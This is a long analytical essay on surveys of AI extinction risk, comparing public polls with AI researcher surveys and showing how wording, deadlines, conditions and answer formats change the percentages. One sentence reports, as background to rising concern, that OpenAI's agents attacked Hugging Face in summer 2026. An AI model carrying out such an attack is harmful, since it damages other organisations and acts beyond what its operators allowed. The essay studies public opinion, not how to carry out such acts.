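Most surveys of public attitudes to AI give only a snapshot, and comparable figures over long periods are rare, according to Our World in Data, a website that collects long-run statistics. YouGov has asked its question about AI and the end of the human race repeatedly, which makes it valuable even though the results don't follow a smooth trend.

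Concern seems to have fallen at first. YouGov's total was 46% in April 2023, and the survey described by MarketingProfs, which used much the same wording, found 36% at the end of 2024. By September 2026, concern had risen steeply among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern among liberals at 42% in 2023 and 61% now, and among conservatives at 45% and 44%.

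Other polls from 2026 also found more alarm on the left. The table includes figures from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, which reports on a poll conducted for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. The first and third rows compare liberals with conservatives, the fourth compares Harris voters with Trump voters, and the others compare Democrats with Republicans.

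| Date | Answer | Left | Right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% | YouGov |
| March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 70% | 60% | The Express Tribune |
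| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | ABC News |

The rise probably reflects the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, laboratory staff signed their open letter and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread worldwide. Public First did its interviews within a week of his resignation.

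General concern about AI was stable before the summer. In a Pew Research Center survey from 22 to 28 June, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. The figure had been 51% in August 2024. Some specific worries grew over those two years. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71%. Concern was also still rising among young adults, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

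The best evidence that concern about AI rose over the summer is the change between YouGov's March and September figures. In March, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end humanity. That should include everyone who was worried about AI, yet by September the figures for AI alone were higher among both liberals and conservatives. This is only suggestive, because naming AI may have raised the September figures, as naming a cause did in 2023.

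The events of the summer also can't easily explain why only liberals became more worried, since conservatives read the same news. Politics may be part of the reason. Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News. His supporters may have followed his lead, and his opponents may have become more worried because they don't trust him to deal with the problem. The polls can't separate these explanations.

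In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in Public First's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of humanity's end are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which it describes as little different from its result in March. Fear of a catastrophe and opinions of AI in everyday life can apparently change independently, as the surveys of researchers also suggest.

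Polls from October 2026 onwards give no sign of a further surge. The 33% who saw a high risk of extinction that month can't be compared exactly with any earlier figure, but it is no higher than Public First's 37% in September. In the same October poll, 57% said that AI was bad for society. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll on 8 October, but its interviews took place from 24 to 28 September, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026). In that poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The latter figure doesn't show how many people expect the government to fail.

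### Outside the United States

Nearly all of these polls are American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the warnings of September 2026, but "impact" covers far more than extinction.

In a Russian online poll of 1,800 adults, conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026, the firm Russian Field asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Of the respondents, 18% said the fears were definitely justified, 41% said they were more or less justified, 31% thought them exaggerated, and 10% couldn't say. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* gives the total for the first two groups as "over 60%", but the figures add up to 59%.

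Among Russians over 60, 68% thought fears of losing control of AI were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. YouGov found the opposite age pattern in the United States in 2023, which suggests that American results may not carry over to other countries, although the Russian question didn't mention extinction.

If American adults and published AI researchers give different answers, part of the reason could be that most of the researchers aren't American.

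## Whether the questions concern the same event and the same period

In 2023, the median US adult put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%, while the median published AI researcher put the chance of extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline, at 5%. These differences in wording don't explain the gap, because the researchers were asked about more outcomes over a longer period, which should have made their estimate higher.

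The table compares the main questions. The fieldwork date is when people answered, which can be long before the results appear.

| Group | Survey | Outcome | Condition | Deadline | Fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | AI Impacts, general version | Extinction or disempowerment | None | None | October 2023, December 2024 |
| Researchers | AI Impacts, control version | Extinction or disempowerment because people can't control AI | None | None | October 2023, December 2024 |
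| Researchers | AI Impacts, 100-year version | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 100 years | October 2023, December 2024 |
| Researchers | Grace and colleagues, five outcomes | Extremely bad, such as extinction | HLMI exists | None | October 2023 |
| Researchers | Cybernews | Catastrophe caused by AI | None | This century | October 2026 |
| Safety leaders | Summit on Existential Security | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | None | 2100 | February 2026 |
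| Public | Rethink Priorities | Extinction | None | 2100 | June 2023 |
| Public | Yahoo News and YouGov | AI destroying humanity | None | None reported | October 2025 |
| Public | Public First | AI destroying humanity | None | None reported | September 2026 |
| Public | Ipsos | Extinction due to the growth of AI | None | None reported | October 2026 |

### Extinction alone, or extinction and disempowerment

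A consistent person must give "extinction or disempowerment" at least as high a probability as extinction alone, because every case of extinction also counts towards the broader outcome. If E is extinction caused by AI, and D is permanent disempowerment that leaves survivors, then

P(E or D) = P(E) + P(D),

and P(D) can't be less than zero. A researcher who answers 5% for the broader outcome therefore gives extinction at most 5%. If she thinks disempowerment accounts for three of her five percentage points, she gives extinction 2%.

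Since this is true of each person, it is also true of a group's median. If AI Impacts had asked the same researchers about extinction alone, consistent answers would have had a median of 5% or lower. If Rethink Priorities had asked the public about extinction or disempowerment, consistent answers would have had a median of 15% or higher. Matching the outcomes could widen the gap but not narrow it, so the mismatch can't explain why the public's figure is higher.

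Katja Grace of AI Impacts concedes that extinction may be a small part of the researchers' 5%, and there are good reasons to think it much less likely than other disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction. The collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction either, so anyone who argues from collapse to extinction must also explain what would kill the survivors.

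At least one study, a 2022 forecasting study cited by Grace and colleagues, asked experts about extinction alone. Its AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 10%. The public was asked about the same outcome and deadline, and its median was five times as high. But the study had only 59 specialists, some of whom worked on nuclear or biological risks instead of AI.

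People who quote the researchers often leave out disempowerment. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, describes the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The 10% median covered extinction or disempowerment, so it is compatible with either a 10% or a 1% chance that everyone dies. Scher also added the condition "if we keep building it", which the AI Impacts question didn't include.

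The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of "humanity's downfall" before 2050, which it defined as extinction or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors gave this a probability of 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low or that nobody knows enough to estimate it. A reader who sees only the phrase "humanity's downfall" could easily mistake the professors' figure for the probability of extinction alone.

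Public figures who give odds don't all mean the same event either. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–20%, and that Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei isn't necessarily more worried, because things can go really badly without human extinction. Insiders also use the shorthand p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. Each speaker can therefore choose the scenario and the deadline.

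Some expert estimates are for events far smaller than human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions this result just after Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and rightly calls it less alarming, since a million people are about one in 8,000 of the world's population. But NDTV reduces the experts' separate estimates for 18 risks to a single 10% chance.

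The inclusion argument works only when one outcome contains the other. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, forecasters and the public. In late spring 2026 it asked about a global catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Neither this outcome nor "extinction or disempowerment" contains the other, because a tenth of people dying and humanity losing control of its future could each happen alone. A consistent person could therefore give either outcome the higher probability, and logic alone can't show how to adjust one figure for comparison with the other.

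### By 2100, or ever

The same reasoning applies to deadlines. A consistent person can't think extinction by 2100 is more likely than extinction at any time, because the second includes the first. The general version of the researchers' question had no deadline, which should have made their figure higher than the public's. Even the 100-year version, which also had a median of 5% in 2023, ran until 2123.

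In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace combines the three versions of her question by arguing that anyone who gives at least a 5% chance to a catastrophe within 100 years, or to one caused by loss of control, must give at least 5% to a catastrophe from any AI-related cause at any time. The researchers and the public were asked about different outcomes and deadlines. Both differences should make the researchers' answer higher, yet the public's median was three times as high.

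Short deadlines can make the comparison much more misleading. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* also reports Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. The public's 15% covers almost eight decades, so comparing it directly with these ten-year figures can make the researchers seem less alarmed than they are.

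To compare the figures, one has to assume something about how the risk is distributed over time. The simplest assumption is that the chance of extinction is the same every year. Call it h. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, and the chance of surviving n years in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ. The total chance of extinction over n years is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

Solving for the yearly risk gives

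h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

The public answered in 2023, 77 years before 2100, so its 15% implies a yearly risk of

1 − 0.85^(1/77) = 0.0021, or 0.21%.

A 10% chance within a decade implies

1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 0.0105, or 1.05%.

Applying the same formula to the researchers' 100-year version allows all three answers to be compared over the same period. The researchers' row still covers extinction or disempowerment, while the other two rows cover only extinction.

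| Answer | Risk per year | Over ten years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2023: 5% within 100 years | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Public in 2023: 15% by 2100 | 0.21% | 2.1% | 15% |
| Hubinger in 2026: 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 10% | 54% |

On this assumption, Hubinger thinks extinction is about five times as likely in any given year as the median US adult does, even though his percentage is lower. His answer was "more than 10%", so five times is a minimum. The researchers' 5% becomes 3.9% for extinction by 2100, which slightly widens the gap between them and the public.

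However, a constant yearly risk is a poor model of AI. Over a long enough time, any constant risk adds up to near certainty. Even at 0.05% a year, the total passes 50% after about 1,400 years. So a researcher who gives a 5% chance with no deadline must expect the yearly risk to fall towards zero at some point, perhaps because people will by then have either lost control of AI or learned to keep control of it.

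The risk probably also depends on when very capable AI arrives. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who is mainly afraid of HLMI should expect little danger before it exists and much more danger soon afterwards.

The shape of the risk makes a huge difference to the conversion. Suppose someone expects a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years, but thinks that the danger will then drop to 0.05% a year for the remaining 64 years of the century. The total by 2100 is

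1 − 0.9 × 0.9995⁶⁴ = 0.128, or about 13%.

With a constant yearly risk, the same 10% grew to 54%. Someone else might give a 15% chance by 2100 but expect all of the danger to come after 2050, so her figure for the next ten years would be zero. From Hubinger's answer, we can be certain only that his figure for 2100 must also be above 10%. The yearly rates are a useful reminder that ten years and 77 years are very different periods, but they aren't estimates of what anyone believes.

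### If HLMI is built

Neither the researchers' general version nor the public's question has a condition, so this kind of mismatch doesn't affect the comparison of 5% with 15%. It does matter for the five-outcome question, which told researchers to assume that HLMI will exist. To turn a conditional answer into an overall one, it is necessary to consider both the world with HLMI and the world without it:

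P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe given HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe given no HLMI).

The second half of the formula covers weaker AI, which a terrorist might use to design a virus, for instance. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever being built. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if it is built and at 1% if it isn't. Her overall figure is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.042, or 4.2%.

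The overall figure is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it always lies between them. Anyone who thinks HLMI would make a catastrophe more likely must therefore give a lower overall figure than her conditional one. For the researcher in the example to reach the public's 15% overall, she would have to put the chance of catastrophe without HLMI at

(0.15 − 0.04) ÷ 0.2 = 55%.

She would then believe that weaker machines are 11 times as dangerous as machines that outperform people at everything. Some people worry more about human misuse than about superintelligence, but hardly to that extent.

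A better objection is that members of the public may have added a condition to the question. Someone asked about AI wiping out humanity might picture the machines from a film, assume they will exist, and answer 15%. If he thinks there is only a one-in-three chance of such machines by 2100, his overall estimate should be about 5%. We can't tell from the poll how many people did this. But if many did, their 15% should be compared with the researchers' conditional answer to the five-outcome question, which had a median of 5%.

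Journalists can easily leave out a question's conditions when they report a survey. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* begins by reporting that nearly two-thirds of researchers in the Cybernews poll found a major risk within five years plausible. Playtech's fuller account says that 30.4% found it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity in that time. Only 26.2% thought that such AI already existed, and another 21.4% expected it within two years. Many who found the risk plausible may therefore have been judging an AI they didn't expect to exist for some time.

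The condition attached to a question can also change the answer. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a global catastrophe from AI about five times as high in a world of rapid AI progress as in a world of slow progress. They thought fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Quoting the figure for rapid progress as the experts' overall view could exaggerate that view by a factor of nearly five.

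### Whether people answer consistently

These arguments depend on people answering consistently, and the researchers didn't, at least as a group. In 2023, their median was higher for the narrower question about control than for the general one, though that could have been chance.

But AI Impacts had found the same medians in 2022, 10% for the control version and 5% for the general one. Finding the same difference twice makes chance a less convincing explanation, though the 2022 samples were small (162 and 149 people). Perhaps a catastrophe seems more likely when the question describes how it would happen.

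The public may be just as sensitive to wording. "Extinction" is easier to picture than "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the broader question might have produced a median below 15%, even though the inclusion argument implies that people should have given higher answers. Measuring the effect would require an experiment that gives the two wordings to similar groups.

People sometimes get the order right. In the October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll, 63% of Americans thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. That order makes sense if most of them think AI would have to escape control before it could destroy humanity.

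### Answers from different years

Researchers' answers from 2023 or 2024 shouldn't be compared with polls of the public from autumn 2026. AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, during the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation, but it had collected the answers 21 months earlier. In November 2026, TVW still quoted Scher describing the median in the present tense.

Opinion can change considerably in that time. The researchers' median for the general version doubled in the 14 months before December 2024, and according to Portfolio, the date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2042. Only the public's answers came after the events of summer 2026. If researchers have also become more worried, comparing their old answers with new polls overstates how alarmed the public is relative to them.

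It is hard to tell how much of a change in survey answers over time is due to events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of a Harvard audience, taken more than two years after the 2023 survey of researchers, with a question adapted from the general version. The audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. The paper lists progress in AI as one likely reason for the difference, along with the self-selected audience, the choice of ranges instead of exact numbers, and the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question. The last three could account for most of the gap, so the audience's answers don't show that researchers have changed their minds.

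Of the comparisons with percentages from both groups, the closest in date is from 2023, so the events of 2026 can't explain the gap between 15% and 5%.

The most closely matched polls from 2026 are the Cybernews poll of researchers, from 1 to 9 October, and the Ipsos poll of the public, from 9 to 13 October. According to Alliancy, more than four in ten of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In the Ipsos poll, 33% of the public saw a high risk of extinction. The dates are close, but the questions differ. A catastrophe need not mean extinction, and someone who puts the chance at 10% may not call that a high risk.

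The Cybernews result is more useful for comparison with earlier surveys of researchers. In December 2024, 51% of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, so the comparison shows no sign of a large increase in alarm among researchers after the summer of 2026. But Cybernews had only 103 respondents, so its margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if they were a random sample. Also, most of the AI Impacts respondents were asked for a probability with no end date.

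## How the form of the answer changes the percentage

The public's median of 15% comes from a survey in which people answered with a percentage. Many respondents had probably never put a figure on human extinction before, so the number may not reflect a belief they already held. Someone with only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely has to turn that into a percentage on the spot, and the result depends a great deal on the form of the answer.

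### Fifty per cent as "I don't know"

When surveys ask for a probability between 0% and 100%, suspiciously many people answer 50%. *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), by Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, suggests that this is because "it's fifty-fifty" often means "I have no idea" in ordinary speech. People who have no idea may therefore answer 50% without believing that the event is as likely to happen as not.

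This does little harm when the true belief is somewhere near 50% anyway. It matters much more for an event that most people think very unlikely. Suppose that 100 people answer a question about extinction from AI. Twenty of them have no idea and say 50%, while the other 80 say 1% and mean it. The mean is

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8%.

The median is 1%, and 20% of the group answered 10% or more. A newspaper could truthfully report that the average person sees an 11% chance of extinction, or that one in five sees at least a 10% chance, although nobody in the group answered 11% or 10%.

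The median is the only one of the three figures that the noise left alone, which is a good reason to prefer it. But it held steady only because all the sincere answers were the same. In a real survey they are spread out, and then answers of 50% push the median up too. If 20% of the people in Rethink Priorities' survey had answered 50% without meaning it, the half who answered 15% or less would all have been among the 80% who were sincere. So

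50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%

of the sincere respondents would have answered 15% or less, and their own median would have been lower than 15%. Their mean would have been (26 − 10) ÷ 0.8 = 20%, compared with the published 26%.

The 20% is a made-up figure, and the real share could be much smaller. Meaningless answers of 50% can't fully explain the median of 15%. If everyone else had answered 1%, at least half of the sample would have had to answer 50% to raise the median that high.

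### Very small chances on a scale of 0 to 100

Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 should answer 0.01%. If she sticks to whole numbers, she has to choose between 0%, which would mean extinction is impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times her estimate.

Few people use decimals even when they can. In July 2018, 395 Americans in an online survey typed their estimate of the chance that humanity would die out within 100 years from any cause. 20% typed zero and 12% typed 1%, but only 4% typed a number in between. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a guide to presenting numbers to the public, suggests using frequencies such as "1 in 10,000" for chances below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. People face the same difficulty when they have to produce the number themselves.

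Rounding probably affected many of the lowest answers to Rethink Priorities' survey. The most common answer was about 1%, which could have come from people who thought the chance was anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion. But rounding to a whole number changes an answer by less than one percentage point, so it can't turn a tiny probability into 15%.

A percentage scale could also raise the answers of people who have no specific number in mind. People mostly see percentages in forecasts of rain or elections, where the figures tend to be fairly large, so 5% or 10% may seem a reasonable way to say "unlikely". Katja Grace's argument that someone who thought the chance was one in a million would enter 0 or 1 doesn't apply to these people, because they have decided only that catastrophe is unlikely.

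### Careless and agreeable answers

Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific. In the April 2023 survey, they were paid £0.75 for about five minutes (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). People paid per survey have a reason to finish quickly. To catch those who weren't reading, Elsey and Moss included two attention checks and excluded anyone who failed either. They analysed responses from 2,444 of the 2,523 participants.

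An attention check can't detect someone who reads the question carefully and then types the first number that occurs to her. Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary and said more work was needed to make sure that such questions measure real attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions", which people form only because they are asked.

Some respondents may also go along with whatever a question seems to suggest. Asking for the chance of extinction from AI implies that the chance is worth asking about. The public statement about extinction quoted in the June survey may have strengthened this impression.

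People may also adjust their answers to make a good impression. Elsey and Moss thought some might understate their fears to avoid sounding unhinged, while others might overstate them to avoid sounding naive. To test this, they asked respondents in April to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, since people have less reason to disguise their views about what others think. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. So there is no sign that people were exaggerating their own fears, though they could be bad at guessing what others think.

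### "Not at all likely" and 15%

Rethink Priorities ran two surveys in 2023 that used different answer formats. In April, an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely" on a verbal scale. In June, when the survey required a percentage, the median was 15%. The questions differed in more than format, so the two surveys don't show how much of the alarm came from asking for a percentage.

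But the deadlines were different. The April survey asked about extinction within ten years and, separately, within 50 years, while the June survey asked about extinction by 2100, 77 years away. The deadline clearly affected people's answers. In April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so within 50.

Rethink Priorities quoted the 66% in its June report without saying whether it was for ten years or 50, and the deadline matters. If the risk is the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 amounts to about 2% over ten years and 10% over 50. Plenty of people would call a 2% chance "not at all likely", so if the 66% is for ten years, the same person could consistently have given both answers. If it is for 50 years, the typical respondent would have called a 10% chance "not at all likely", even though the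 scale also offered "slightly likely". That would be odd, but possible for someone who expected most of the danger to come later in the century.

The format may have made a difference, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the deadline, so the two surveys are weaker evidence of a format effect than they seem.

Different verbal scales can also produce different percentages. In the same month, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end the human race, twice the 22% who told Rethink Priorities that extinction within 50 years was at least moderately likely. YouGov set no deadline, and Elsey and Moss suggest that its respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. People may also be more willing to choose "somewhat" than "moderately".

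### Few people think of AI first

Surveys can also ask people to compare causes of extinction, which doesn't require them to give a number. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause from a list, an estimated 4% chose AI. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and climate change came second. An asteroid impact and a pandemic (8%) also ranked above AI.

A list still reminds people of causes they might not have thought of. In *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), 1,452 adults in Great Britain wrote down, without a list, the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI or robots. Many more would name climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction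 (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%).

YouGov asked the British public a similar question in 2023, but gave them a list and let them choose up to three items. About 17% chose AI. The list probably raised the figure for AI by more than the gap between 9% and 17%, because YouGov's respondents chose only about two causes each, while most of those in the later survey filled in all three. Choosing fewer causes should have lowered YouGov's figure for AI, and it did lower YouGov's figure for climate change, which was 38%. Elsey and Moss suggest that without a list, people may not think of AI, or may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly.

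None of this directly contradicts the 15%, since someone who gives AI a 15% chance of causing extinction and nuclear war a 20% chance would name nuclear war first. But the figures are hard to believe together. Elsey and Moss also cite a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which asked Americans to name their top three causes of extinction by 2100, the same deadline as in the June survey. About 7% named AI. Since about half of Americans gave AI a chance of 15% or more, at least 43% must have given it that chance but would not name it among their top three.

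If those people really thought that three other causes were likelier, each of the three would need a chance of at least 15% too. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the chances of the different causes add up:

4 × 15 = 60%.

More than four in ten Americans would then have to believe that humanity will probably be extinct by 2100. Some people do believe that, but surely not that many.

The two surveys had different respondents, and leaving AI off a list isn't the same as judging it less likely than the causes on the list. A respondent who wrote "nuclear war, climate change, a virus" may never have considered AI. But if people like her hadn't thought about AI until they read the other survey's question, the 15% would be more a reaction to the question than an opinion they already held.

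### Odds of 1 in X

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages. In 2022 it held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. Alongside the tournament, it asked 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, some of the same questions, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute.

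When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed participants from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The participants then gave the chance of each disaster as "1 in X", filling in X themselves.

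The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, and for extinction from AI it was 1 in 30 million. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI fell by a factor of

30,000,000 ÷ 50 = 600,000.

Taken literally, the graduates' answers mean they first thought extinction from AI was about as likely as drawing the ace of spades from a pack of cards, and then less likely than a random baby becoming president.

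In the follow-up, people answered in a different format, but they had also just read about several extremely rare events. Those examples may have acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. We therefore can't conclude that the second answer is the real one, or that percentages only make people sound frightened. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader proposed separating the two effects by showing one group the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group odds for more ordinary events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die or the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

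The odds format has its own faults. X has no upper limit, so people who want to say "extremely unlikely" can keep adding zeros, and each zero cuts the probability by a factor of ten. A larger X also means a smaller risk, which is easy to get backwards.

Separate research gives some reason to expect higher answers when people respond in percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20". If a percentage feels smaller than the same risk stated as odds, people need a larger percentage to express the same level of fear. This could explain why the institute got higher answers with percentages, but hardly why the difference was so large.

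Probably neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million describes what the graduates believed. If they had even a rough probability in mind, a change of format and a few examples couldn't have changed their answers by a factor of 600,000. They may have believed only that extinction was very unlikely, and answered 2% or 1 in 30 million depending on how they were asked.

### Whether experts are immune

Experts have some of the same difficulties turning what they know into numbers, even on subjects they know thoroughly. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus from medical experts. They had to mark their estimates on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1, and felt uncomfortable because the line gave them so little to go by. When they had to put several estimates on one line, they seemed to space the marks out partly for appearance. Asking them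 to picture a hundred patients of a certain kind didn't work well either, because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands that they could hardly imagine that many.

The form of the question also affects AI researchers' answers, but far less than it affected the graduates'. In 2023, AI Impacts got a mean of 9% with one question format and 16.2% with the other, a difference of less than a factor of two.

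The graduates had to make a much bigger switch, though, and the Forecasting Research Institute didn't try the odds format on its experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, giving a personal opinion in the comments on the institute's announcement, expected both groups to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the critic who had raised the problem replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the experts' estimates fell by a factor of 10,000 instead of 600,000, their median of 3% for extinction from AI would become about 1 in 330,000, which few people would quote as a warning.

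Skilled forecasters do use very small numbers when they have the chance. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the institute's tournament, counts 13 forecasts out of 161 that were no higher than about 1 in 8 trillion. Some participants, mostly superforecasters, answered exactly zero. The analysis assumes that they meant "astronomically low", since nobody can be infinitely certain that humanity will survive, and it leaves the zeros out of its averages.

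It is also hard to train people to do better, because events this rare provide almost no feedback. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that there is very little research on how accurate people are when probabilities are low. He thinks people may be unable to tell such small chances apart, in which case the true risk could be lower than the forecasts.

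### How much weight the public's 15% can bear

These are the main estimates of extinction from AI that members of the public have given in different formats:

| Respondents | Deadline | Form of answer | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, April 2023 | 10 years | Verbal scale | 9% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| US adults, April 2023 | 50 years | Verbal scale | 22% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
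| US adults, June 2023 | 2100 | Percentage | Median 15% | Rethink Priorities |
| Graduates, 2022 | 2100 | Percentage | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Graduates, follow-up | 2100 | 1 in X | Median 1 in 30 million | Forecasting Research Institute |

The US adults' 15% and the graduates' 2% are especially hard to reconcile because both are percentages for the same event by the same date. The respondents were different, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so opinion may have changed. The graduates also answered questions about other disasters, and may have given AI a lower percentage to leave room for those. But their median for extinction from all causes was only 5%, a third of what US adults later gave for AI alone.

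The 15% is reasonable evidence that many Americans don't dismiss the possibility of extinction from AI when asked about it. It doesn't support the claim that the typical American puts the chance near 15%, let alone that the public thinks extinction is three times as likely as AI researchers do. The researchers' median was 5% in the same year. When members of the public have answered in percentages, their median has sometimes been well above 5% and sometimes well below it.

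The format effects don't show that researchers are more alarmed than the public. Even if the graduates' 1 in 30 million is taken as the public's real opinion, it can't be compared with the researchers' 5%, because the researchers answered in percentages. Their answer might also have been far lower if AI Impacts had shown them the odds of being killed by lightning and asked for 1 in X.

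## What happens when both groups are asked the same question

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked specialists and members of the public the same questions about AI disasters, with the same wording and deadlines. It did so first in its 2022 tournament and again in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered regular rounds of forecasting questions since June 2025.

LEAP's three groups are experts, members of the US public, and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists who have been unusually accurate about short-range questions, mostly in geopolitics. They don't need special knowledge of AI.

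### A deadly accident by 2050

In LEAP's ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, all three groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

The specialists were clearly more alarmed here, but the event needs only 50 deaths to count, and extinction would kill more than 150 million times as many people. The experts and superforecasters were mostly thinking of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and of cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

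They also expected the event fairly soon. If it happens at all, both groups gave it an even chance of happening by 2035. For superforecasters, that works out at roughly

0.7 × 0.5 = 35%

by 2035, the same chance that the public gave for the whole period to 2050.

The experts expected an accident even though most of them thought AI would be good for the United States. A month earlier, LEAP had asked what effect AI would have on the country over the next 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, compared with 42% of the public. The superforecasters, who were the most positive about AI, also gave the highest odds of a deadly accident.

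### Who the experts and the public are

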